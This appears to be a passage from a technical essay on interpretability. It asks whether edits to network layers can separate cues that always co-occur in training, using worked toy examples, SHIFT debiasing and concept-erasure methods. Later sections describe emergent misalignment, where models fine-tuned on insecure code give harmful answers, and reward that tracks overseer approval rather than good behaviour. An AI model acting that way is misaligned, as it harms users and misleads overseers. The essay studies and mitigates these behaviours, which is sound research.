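Every edit at L gives A and B the same output. The proof assumes nothing about the edit e, so it also covers non-linear and learned edits. If an edit adds random noise, A and B get the same distribution of outputs.

Let N be the same picture with neither cue. An edit that removes the first cue should change the output for A to the output for N and leave the output for B unchanged. But the edited outputs for A and B are equal, so both conditions can hold only if F(h(N)) = F(h(B)). In that case neither cue has any effect on its own, and an edit that does nothing would also meet both conditions.

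For example, a network could have one hidden unit that computes h = 0.5a + 0.5b, where a is 1 if a coin is present and b is 1 if a wall is present, and an output equal to h.

| Change | Output for coin alone | Output for wall alone | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove the coin from the picture | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set h to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.5 from h | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
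| Set a to 0 before the network computes h | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To imitate removing the coin, an edit at the hidden unit would have to turn 0.5 into 0 for one picture and leave it at 0.5 for another. The best compromise is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 for both pictures.

When both cues are present, subtracting 0.5 gives the right output for removing the coin. It also gives the right output for removing the wall, because removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. An experimenter who had only paired pictures might report that this edit removes the coin, but could just as well say it removes the wall. Nothing in the hidden unit or after it makes one description more accurate than the other.

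### Near-mergers

Some networks rarely give two different inputs exactly the same representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard language models almost never give two different prompts the same final activation. The functions in these models are so smooth that such a collision can occur only for a set of weights with zero volume. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot move them into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026)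 sketches an extension of the proof to the models' output probabilities.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks. Two inputs that leave every unit in a ReLU layer switched off have the same activation there, and small changes to the weights don't necessarily alter this. Limited numerical precision can also make different activations identical. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) shows that for some pairs of long, nearly identical sequences, the final activations get closer together as the sequences grow, until the computer's number format can no longer represent the difference.

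When a small difference remains, an edit can amplify it. Suppose the coin has the feature direction u and the wall has v, both of length 1, with a cosine of ρ between them. A linear edit P that keeps the coin and deletes the wall must satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. It follows that P(u − ρv) = u. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²), so P must stretch it by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²).

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that this is the smallest possible gain for such an edit. The gain is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9, 7.1 for 0.99 and 22.4 for 0.999. Imperfect edits face a similar limit. If the edit changes the coin's activation by at most δ, leaves at most ε of the wall's and has a gain of at most K, then

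δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 1 the two errors add up to at least 1, whatever the gain.

In the earlier linear network with 100 hidden units, the activations for the two cues share a component of length 0.59 and differ by a vector of length 0.14. Their cosine is about 0.97, so they are not quite parallel, and a linear edit with a gain of about 4.3 can keep the coin's activation and delete the wall's. The edited network outputs 0.5 for a coin alone and 0 for a wall alone.

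This shows that the layer distinguishes the cues, but the unedited network hardly uses the distinction, since its outputs for them differ by only about 0.01. The difference in the activations is left over from the random starting weights, and training never adjusted the later weights to use it. The edit converts this difference into a change along the direction that the later weights do use. If an experimenter instead only made the difference ten times larger, the two outputs would differ by about 0.1, and which cue got the higher output would depend on the random seed.

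Other variation in the pictures also limits amplification. If the background shifts activations along the difference direction with a standard deviation of 0.07 (half the gap between the cues), even the best threshold misclassifies coin and wall 16 per cent of the time. The edit would not lower this error rate, because it would amplify the background's contribution along with the cue's.

The bound from *Hidden not Deleted* also rules out linear edits when ρ = −1, as in the code h = a − b. But this code does not merge the cues, because cue A makes h positive and cue B makes it negative. Applying a ReLU to h therefore keeps A and deletes B. Every edit, linear or not, is ruled out only when h(A) = h(B).

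### Routes around the layer

Premise 2 fails if any information reaches the output without passing through L. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a set of activations a cut if the output depends on the input only through them. In a standard transformer, the activations at all positions of one layer form a cut. The activation at a single position usually doesn't, because later layers can also use activations at other positions. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the activation for either word alone from one review to the other at layer 2 of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

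Skip connections create the same problem. They add a block's input to its output, so a layer inside the block may merge two cues while the skip connection carries both past it, and the cut has to come after the addition. For an agent with memory, the cut must also include the memory, which might hold information about a coin from several frames ago. But if everything in memory came through L, the memory can't restore a distinction that L has lost.

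A bypass can make a selective edit possible even at a layer that merges the cues. Suppose the hidden unit still computes h = 0.5a + 0.5b, but the output is now the larger of h and 0.5b, with the wall's signal also reaching the output without passing through h. The unedited outputs are still 0.5 for either cue alone and 1 for both. Setting h to 0 gives 0 for a coin alone, 0.5 for a wall alone and 0.5 for both, the same outputs the unedited network would give if the coin were removed from the input. No edit to h can remove the wall's effect, because the bypass keeps the output at 0.5 or more whenever a wall is present.

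Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if an experimenter replaces all the activations at a complete cut with those from another input, the network gives exactly that input's output. So if a network responds differently to A and B, none of its complete cuts merges them.

### Edits that use outside information

An experimenter can also get around the argument by choosing the edit based on the picture. In the one-unit network, subtracting 0.5 only when the picture shows a coin always produces the output for a missing coin. This breaks premise 3, because the edit depends on the picture as well as on h. The experimenter has added a new route for the coin's signal, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden unit already had one.

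Some research on concept erasure, which tries to delete a named property from activations, explicitly rules out using a label for that property. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) requires the erasing function to work from the activations alone, so that it can also handle unlabelled examples.

Activations from a separating input don't by themselves split a merged representation. Suppose an experimenter records h for a picture with a coin and no wall, then copies it into another run. If L merges the cues, h is identical for a matching picture with a wall and no coin. The copy therefore transfers the information that one of the two cues is present, but not which one. Activations recorded from the same picture at an earlier layer could transfer the coin itself.

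### Earlier edits, new weights and forced outputs

The most useful workaround is to edit a layer before L. In the one-unit network, setting a to 0 before the network computes h has the same effect as removing the coin from the picture, as the last row of the table shows. This edit shows how the output changes when the coin's signal is missing. But the edited activations still pass through L, which gives the coin's signal and the wall's the same activation, so replacing one with the other in an earlier layer doesn't change the output. An earlier edit can therefore remove either cue, but it doesn't reveal a hidden preference for one of them.

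Changing the weights can separate the cues if the change affects L or an earlier layer. If L merges the cues exactly, retraining only the later layers cannot separate them, because those layers still receive identical activations. The training data must also include inputs that separate the cues. For example, suppose the one-unit network is retrained to output 1 for a coin alone, 0 for a wall alone and 1 for both. The hidden unit's two weights can then move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, so that the network follows the coin. This shows that the network can learn the distinction, but the result describes the retrained network rather than the original, and with different labels the network would have learned to follow the wall.

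A third option is to add whatever vector produces the desired output. If an experimenter wants the agent to stop heading for the wall, some change to the activation will probably make it stop. This is useful for controlling the agent, but it doesn't show what the network would do with a coin alone. At a merged layer, the vector has the same effect on coin and wall. And since the experimenter chose it for its effect on the output, it need not match the activation that either cue would produce.

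Such a vector may also work through parts of the network that natural inputs never use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small ReLU example with two classes and two typical activations for each. Adding the difference between the class averages to an activation from the second class switches the network's answer to the first class. For one of the second class's two activations, the switch happens entirely through a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural activation of either class. The edit therefore produces the expected answer through a different mechanism from the one that produces it for natural inputs.

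Learned edits can mislead in a similar way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction such that copying an activation's component along it from one input to another changes the output as desired. On the film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with a standard objective on the last activation before the output. In six small models, copying the component along one learned direction moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as switching the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input.

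A simple example shows how this could make cues appear separate. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first records the difference between coin and wall, which the later layers don't use, and the second records their sum, which sets the output. Exchanging a coin for a wall changes only the first coordinate, by 1, so copying the whole activation from one picture to the other doesn't affect the output. But copying only the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, moves the activation by (½, ½) and changes the output by ½. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, in which a direction combines a part that the output doesn't depend on with a part that normally doesn't vary. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), other researchers dispute how common it is in practice. The leftover differences between always-paired cues seem to be a natural place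 for the illusion, because the inputs vary along them and training put no pressure on the later weights to use them. Copying the whole activation is a good check, since it has no effect in this example.

Another check measures whether an edited activation resembles natural ones. The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations more than two standard deviations from the natural average, after allowing for correlations between coordinates. This check also needs inputs that separate the cues. In the one-unit network, paired pictures give h = 0 or h = 1. If these are equally common, the average is 0.5, so an edit that produces 0.5 passes even though no training picture produces that value. In a layer with separate coordinates, paired pictures give (0, 0) or (1, 1). A real coin without a wall gives (1, 0), which differs from the average in a direction where paired pictures never vary, so the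 check would flag it as extremely abnormal.

### Separate directions without independent control

A merged representation makes selective edits impossible, but separate directions do not guarantee that such edits are possible, even when the directions are at right angles. Right angles are not necessary either, although *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that an experimenter can change two features independently only if their directions are at right angles.

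Two cues don't need orthogonal directions to be edited separately, because the effect of an edit depends on how later layers read the activation. For example, the directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) from the first section overlap. If later layers measure the second cue by projecting onto v, adding u changes that measurement. If they instead multiply the second coordinate by 5/3, they recover the second cue exactly, and adding u doesn't affect it.

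Cain (2026) shows more generally, in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, that the angles between directions can change while a network's outputs stay the same. This can happen if we multiply h by an invertible matrix and multiply the weights of the linear layer that takes h as input by the inverse. Cain did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits. All its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about 28 per cent of the activations' nearest neighbours changed. An angle alone therefore can't show whether two cues can be controlled independently.

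Even if two cues have directions at right angles, an edit can fail because the experimenter may edit the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a layer with separate coordinates for coin and wall (+1 for present, −1 for absent), a probe trained on paired pictures weights both equally, so its direction is (1, 1). Deleting this direction to erase the coin changes the activation for a picture with both objects from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which removes both cues. A picture with a coin and no wall has the activation (1, −1), which is at right angles to the probe's direction, so the deletion leaves the coin intact. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a probe relies on both properties, the first deletion mixes them, and later deletions cannot undo the damage. Repeating the procedure many times can erase the whole activation. A related problem is that the cues' directions can be nearly parallel.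 In a set of celebrity photographs, this is true of "beard" and "necktie" because the two mostly appear together on men, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair.

Even a perfect eraser would have trouble with cues that always occur together. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that if an edit removes all information about a concept C from the activations X, the edited activations Z satisfy

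I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | C).

The left side is the information that Z retains about X, and the right side is the information left in X once C is known. Suppose a layer records whether a coin is present, whether a wall is present and which of four equally common backgrounds the level has. If the coin and wall always occur together and are present half the time, X contains three bits, one for the pair and two for the background. Once we know whether the coin is present, only the two background bits remain. An eraser that removes all information about the coin on these data must also remove all information about the wall, because the wall reveals whether a coin is present. This holds even if the layer stores the two cues in perpendicular directions.

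Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether making feature directions closer to perpendicular makes edits more selective. They took an SAE with 65,536 latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on maths problems, penalising the squared dot products between latent directions. They then froze those directions, inserted the SAE halfway through the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it.

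Their theory treats an activation as X = DZ, where the columns of D are feature directions of length 1 and Z lists the features' strengths. Later layers read the strengths by projecting back onto the same directions, which gives DᵀDZ. If all the directions were at right angles, this would equal Z. Suppose an experimenter adds δ to one feature's strength. The researchers compare the resulting output probabilities with those that a perfectly isolated edit would give. Averaged over features, the expected squared difference is at most

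½‖M‖² E‖(DᵀD − I)Z‖² + ½‖M‖² δ²(d − 1)μ

where M turns strengths into output scores, ‖M‖ is its largest gain, d is the number of features and μ is the average squared dot product between two different directions. The first term covers interference that exists before the edit, and the second covers interference from the edit itself. For two features with cosine ρ, the second term is ½‖M‖²δ²ρ², which is zero at right angles.

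This is an upper bound, so large overlaps don't prove that an edit will have side effects. It is also weak for a large dictionary. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 65,536 directions can't all be exactly perpendicular. They can be nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 0.02, but so many small overlaps add up. A standard result that the researchers cite implies that (d − 1)μ must be at least 27. A large edit can then push the bound above 2, where it guarantees nothing, because the squared difference between two lists of probabilities can never exceed 2.

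Miller and colleagues found latents for 12 male first names and swapped one name's latent for another's in 30 maths problems, which gave 3,960 cases. The old name almost always disappeared from the model's answer. The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of answers without the penalty and in 74.9 per cent with the strongest penalty, while the share of correct solutions barely changed. When the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for words beginning with "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

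With animals instead of names, the new animal appeared in 90.6 per cent of answers without the penalty and 93.4 per cent with the strongest one, a difference too small to mean much. In Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often, although the edits didn't always remove the old one. In the main experiment, a measure of how much of the original answer's wording survived rose from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strongest, but fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties.

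The experiment supports the idea that less overlap helps. But even though each name had its own latent, a quarter of the swaps failed to produce the new name under the strongest penalty. Checking whether the answers stay correct is also a lenient test of side effects, because the solutions to these problems don't depend on the person's name. The experiment also doesn't test the hardest case, cues that always occur together in training, because names sometimes occur apart. Mueller and colleagues found that steering latents can change other concepts even when each latent tracks only one.

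### Finding the layer where two cues merge

To find where a network merges a coin and a wall, an experimenter needs matched sets of four pictures: both objects, coin only, wall only and neither. The sets should cover many levels, with the objects in varied positions, so that a decoder can't succeed by learning where something was painted out. An untrained copy of the network provides a baseline. The procedure then has five steps:

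1. Compare the network's outputs for coin-only and wall-only pictures. If they differ clearly and consistently, no complete cut merges the cues in those levels. If they are the same, the network may have merged the cues or may simply treat them alike.
2. Identify the complete cuts, including all positions, skip connections and any memory. To check each one, run the network on a picture with neither object and copy in all the cut's activations from the matching picture with both. The output should match the output for both objects exactly. If it doesn't, the site is not a complete cut.
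3. At each cut, train a flexible, non-linear decoder to distinguish coin-only from wall-only pictures, and test it on levels it hasn't seen. Do the same in the untrained copy.
4. Look for the first cut where accuracy falls to chance, and try stronger decoders there before concluding that the cues have merged. With 400 test pictures, the standard error near 50 per cent is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53 per cent is compatible with guessing.
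5. Train an edit just before this cut and another at the cut, both to remove the coin and leave the wall. Test them on new levels. If the cut merges the cues, only the earlier edit can succeed.

Copying whole activations is useful in the second step, but it can't show where the cues merge, because replacing coin-only activations with wall-only ones changes the output by the same amount at every complete cut, whether the cues merge early, late or not at all.

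Once a complete cut has merged two inputs, every later cut merges them too, because each is a function of the one before. An ideal decoder's accuracy therefore can't rise with depth. If a real decoder does better in a later layer, the earlier layer held the information in a form the decoder couldn't read. This doesn't apply to partial cuts, which may receive new information from elsewhere. In *StateSwap* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, prompts asked a language model either to support answers or to eliminate them. Activations at a marker in the prompt were mixed in the early layers, clearly separated in the middle layers and less separated later. *StateSwap* used this pattern to choose layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B for its edits. The early mixing isn't evidence of a merger, because attention could have brought the distinction to the marker from other positions. Deeper layers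 may lose some separation without merging the inputs completely. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) found that later layers of a LLaMA model often put similar tokens in overlapping regions, which makes them harder to tell apart but not identical. In a convolutional classifier, average pooling is a good place to start looking for a merger.

For the last step, *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a test that the philosopher Harding calls a control condition. After an edit to one property, a probe for another property should still give roughly the same predictions. The wall probe must be trained on pictures that separate the cues. If it passes the test, the edit preserved information about the wall. Comparing the network's outputs with those for real wall-only pictures shows whether the edit also preserved the wall's effect on the output.

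## When earlier training has already separated the cues

The impossibility argument applies only to a layer that gives both cues the same activation. Many networks train in stages, and two cues that always occur together in the last stage may have occurred separately in earlier ones. If earlier training included coins without walls and walls without coins, the network can start the last stage with a separate feature direction for each cue, and an edit can then remove one direction and keep the other.

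Suppose earlier training left a layer with h = au + bv, where u and v are unit vectors at right angles. The last stage of training keeps this layer fixed and trains a linear readout, starting from zero, on pictures that show both objects or neither. As in the one-layer model, the readout learns to respond equally to both cues, with weights w = (u + v)/2. An experimenter who knows v can delete the component of h along v, then retrain the readout on the same paired pictures.

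| Stage | Output for coin alone | Output for wall alone | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout trained on paired pictures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Component along v deleted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Readout retrained with v still deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last stage doesn't require a picture of a coin by itself, but the experimenter still has to obtain v and decide to delete it rather than u.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

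In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested such an edit on a classifier that sorts biographies by profession. All the professors in its training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers ran the biographies through the language model Pythia-70M with its weights frozen, averaged its activations over each text, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

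Their method, SHIFT, uses SAEs trained on the language model's activations for random text from The Pile, a large general collection. For each latent f, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss m on a training biography x would change if the latent were zero:

effect = m(x with f set to 0) − m(x)

They estimated each latent's effect from gradients, because running the model once per latent would be slow, and selected the 67 latents with the largest effects. They then inspected the passages in The Pile that activated each latent most strongly, and the words whose predicted probability changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to write "husband" or "née". The latents they kept included one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They set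 the 55 latents to zero and, in one version, retrained the linear classifier on the original biographies.

| Method | Agreement with profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
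| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Since the four groups are equally large, these figures can also be used to calculate the accuracy on male nurses and female professors, for whom the two cues conflict. The original classifier got 24.5 per cent of them right. SHIFT raised this to 84.5 per cent, and retraining raised it to 91.1 per cent. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the retraining data, but the classifier didn't start using it again because the gender latents stayed at zero.

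The concept bottleneck is a classifier that receives only a text's similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so it also relies on a person's knowledge of the task. The two rows that use gender labels show what an experimenter could do using the balanced set. Choosing latents by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with the labels, and better in the worst group. The researchers could not run SHIFT on individual neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them.

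SHIFT can remove only what its SAEs represent. These SAEs left 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and some information about gender could remain there. Gender is also an easy cue to recognise, because many of the latents responded to pronouns or names.

No biographies of male nurses were used to train the classifier or choose the latents. But The Pile, which supplied both the SAEs' training text and the passages used to interpret the latents, does contain examples that separate gender from profession, because "she" appears in general text about all kinds of work. If that text had included only female nurses and male professors, one latent could have represented "female" and "nurse" together, and its example passages would not have shown which of the two it tracked.

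Later versions of SHIFT replace the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses either a language model or a probe trained to predict gender, and *SAEBench* (2025) uses the probe to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. A gender probe can single out gender only if its training data include exceptions such as male nurses. These versions are useful for comparing SAEs, but they therefore don't show that SHIFT can work without labelled exceptions. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which used SAEs specialised in rare concepts, doesn't show this either, because it chose the latents with the balanced set. Its specialised SAEs gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 per cent before retraining, compared with 76.0 for general SAEs, but after retraining the figures were 89.5 and 89.0.

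### Removing a concept while the network trains

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned to use the unwanted cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training, so the network can reduce its errors only by using what remains. The removal stops once training ends.

In the linear example, suppose u and v have a cosine of ρ, and the experimenter deletes the component along v during training. A picture with both objects then gives u − ρv, and a readout that starts from zero learns

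w = (u − ρv)/(1 − ρ²).

When the deletion stops, this readout outputs 1 for a coin alone and 0 for a wall alone, even though their directions overlap. If the layer has merged the cues, u − ρv is zero and the readout has nothing to learn from. The readout also has nothing to learn from if the deleted direction is u + v, which a probe trained on paired pictures would find.

The main tests of this method involve language models. The properties that occur together are traits of the answers in the training data rather than cues in the input, but the problem has the same form. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the instructions used to make the examples. These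 asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combined insecure code with a malicious persona. When other researchers presented the same kind of code as teaching material, the misalignment did not appear.

Concept ablation fine-tuning chooses what to remove by comparing the model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tune. It breaks the differences into principal components or SAE latents, and a person or another model reads the texts that activate each one most strongly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare their own results with the published results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The task is to write vulnerable code, which the model did 39.9 per cent of the time before fine-tuning.

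| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Vulnerable code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction blocked in the gradients, 1 pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction blocked in the gradients, 2 passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

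Removing principal components cut misalignment by a factor of eight and kept 83 per cent of the model's gain on the task. The SAE version removed less than half of the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method achieved a roughly tenfold reduction on the two models tested, but notes that it needs SAEs and human interpretation for each model, and that nobody has tested it across a wide range of model sizes.

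The labelled-direction rows show a different kind of failure. For these, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed from each gradient the part that would strengthen a direction separating misaligned from aligned answers, and left the activations unchanged. This worked well after one pass through the data, but most of the misalignment had returned by the second. They suggest that the model had come to encode the persona in other directions.

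Their own method, GRASP, finds the unwanted direction without labels. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, and takes the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix, with output direction p and input direction q. It then starts again from the original model and subtracts that component from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, pqᵀ⟩pqᵀ

This leaves the model's existing use of the direction intact. The proof that GRASP finds the right component assumes that the persona pushes every example's gradient the same way, that the task's effect is spread over many components, and that the persona's effect is much larger than the task's. The researchers justify the last assumption by arguing that the model learned in earlier training to treat the persona and the task as independent, so it gives their constant pairing a low probability. GRASP therefore still relies on earlier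 data that separated the persona from the task, though it needs no new data of this kind.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt that found a smaller benefit from removing a persona direction. In a low-rank fine-tune, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, removing the direction throughout training reduced misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent. Removing a random direction left it at 4.4 per cent. When they trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. Pushing activations away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. Training may have compensated for the push by strengthening the persona.

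*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering nine pairs of traits that appeared together in the training data, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, concept ablation fine-tuning kept less of the wanted trait or more of the unwanted one than the best methods, though the confidence intervals are wide. Their version also had an advantage over the original, because they took the directions from a model trained on the unwanted trait alone. They did this because training on both traits would have mixed the wanted one into the leading components.

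The researchers' preferred method first trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on the unwanted trait alone. This adapter is attached and kept fixed while a second adapter trains on the paired data, and is then discarded. Because the first adapter already accounts for the unwanted trait, little training error is left to push the second adapter towards it. The method deliberately uses an effect that resembles gradient starvation. In one test, the paired data contained only French text written in a letter-shifting cipher. The second adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although its training data contained no ordinary French words. When the first adapter was random but the same size, the results were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The separation therefore came from data the researchers had made to show the cipher without French.

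### How much earlier data does separation need?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied how the amount of one kind of pretraining data affects its representation. They trained small transformers on sequences from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. This gave 12 features to store in four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature,

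Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where the v are unit feature directions. A score of 0 means a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a line with one of them. With 12 features in four dimensions, the average cannot be lower than 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. When one generator supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average.

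The researchers then trained versions of the language model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, a forum with a great deal of toxic content. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. Probes that detected toxicity from the activations of attention heads were on average about one percentage point more accurate with 25 per cent 4chan text than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. To reduce toxicity, the researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads along the probes' directions as the model generated text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the shift harms the model in other ways.

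| Pretraining data | Edit | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
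| 10% forum text | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, a weak edit to the model trained with forum text reduced toxicity more than a strong edit to the clean model, and did much less damage. The advantage was smaller on the other prompts, and when both models had a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the clean model was slightly ahead, with a toxicity score of 13.33 against 14.28. When forum text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, toxicity after editing rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

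These experiments varied how often a feature appeared, not whether it appeared without a particular other feature. In Olmo, the researchers measured probe accuracy and the effects of edits rather than the overlap between directions, so the link to the toy result is indirect. The forum text may also have created a new pairing. If most of the toxic text in a model's training data is written in forum style, the direction for toxicity could include that style, and this would be hard to detect from the loss on ordinary web text.

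Exceptions in the data also don't guarantee clean separation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recounts an example from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from the vector for "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "nurse". Ordinary text mentions plenty of female doctors, but the directions for gender and profession still overlap. SHIFT was applied to the same two cues and succeeded by removing many narrow latents. Removing a single gender direction might also have removed information about profession.

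### Whether the last stage preserves the separation

Marks and colleagues kept the language model fixed, so training on paired biographies could not undo the separation inside it. Most fine-tuning, however, changes the internal layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's original image activations and applied it to the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Only 19 per cent of the original features remained in use, and the SAE's squared error in reconstructing the activations exceeded their total variance. Penalising changes to the activations kept 67 per cent of the features and brought the error almost back to its original level. Because the SAE stayed fixed, the features that fell out of use could have changed direction rather than disappeared. Either way, a direction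 found before fine-tuning may be the wrong one to edit afterwards.

Features that the new task doesn't need are especially at risk. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that large learning rates erased many such features in a simple linear network. If two cues always occur together in the last stage of training, the task may need only one of them. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) measured damage to old features by refitting only the output weights of a fine-tuned network for its original task. Full fine-tuning made the old features noticeably worse for that task, while a method with two very different learning rates left them almost unchanged.

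None of these three studies fine-tuned a network on two cues that always occurred together and then checked whether their directions had merged. The earlier arithmetic suggests that weight decay alone would rarely merge them during a short fine-tune. If the cues enter a layer with identical values, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 leaves 99 per cent of the difference between their weights after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning seems more likely to make the network lose one cue or to move that cue's direction. An experimenter can guard against both problems by keeping the relevant layers fixed, or check for them after fine-tuning by testing the directions again on inputs that separate the cues.

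### Who chooses the intended cue

In the biography task, "professor or nurse" and "man or woman" fit the training labels equally well. If the researchers had kept the gender latents and removed the profession latents, the same procedure would have pushed the classifier towards gender. Someone who knows what the classifier is for therefore has to choose which latents to remove.

Automating this choice still requires either a description of the unwanted trait or an assumption about it. Riché and colleagues gave a language model a written description of the trait and had it score each candidate direction. GRASP instead relies on the assumption that the unwanted trait produces the largest consistent change in the weights. It could remove the skill a developer wanted to teach if that skill were simpler and more surprising than the unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting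 the components and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them.

The judgement gets harder when a person cannot easily recognise the two cues. Marks and colleagues proposed SHIFT partly for cases in which an AI system's good behaviour and its overseer's approval predict reward equally well. A latent that responds to "she" is easy to label, but a latent for what an overseer would approve of might activate on nearly the same passages as one for good behaviour. A person who couldn't find passages where the two latents differ would have no basis for choosing between them.

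The CoinRun agent has a more basic problem because it learned from scratch, with no earlier training on coins without walls. An agent built on an image model already trained on pictures of coins in other places might start with a usable coin direction. Its developer would still have to find that direction, keep it intact during training, and specify that the goal was the coin.
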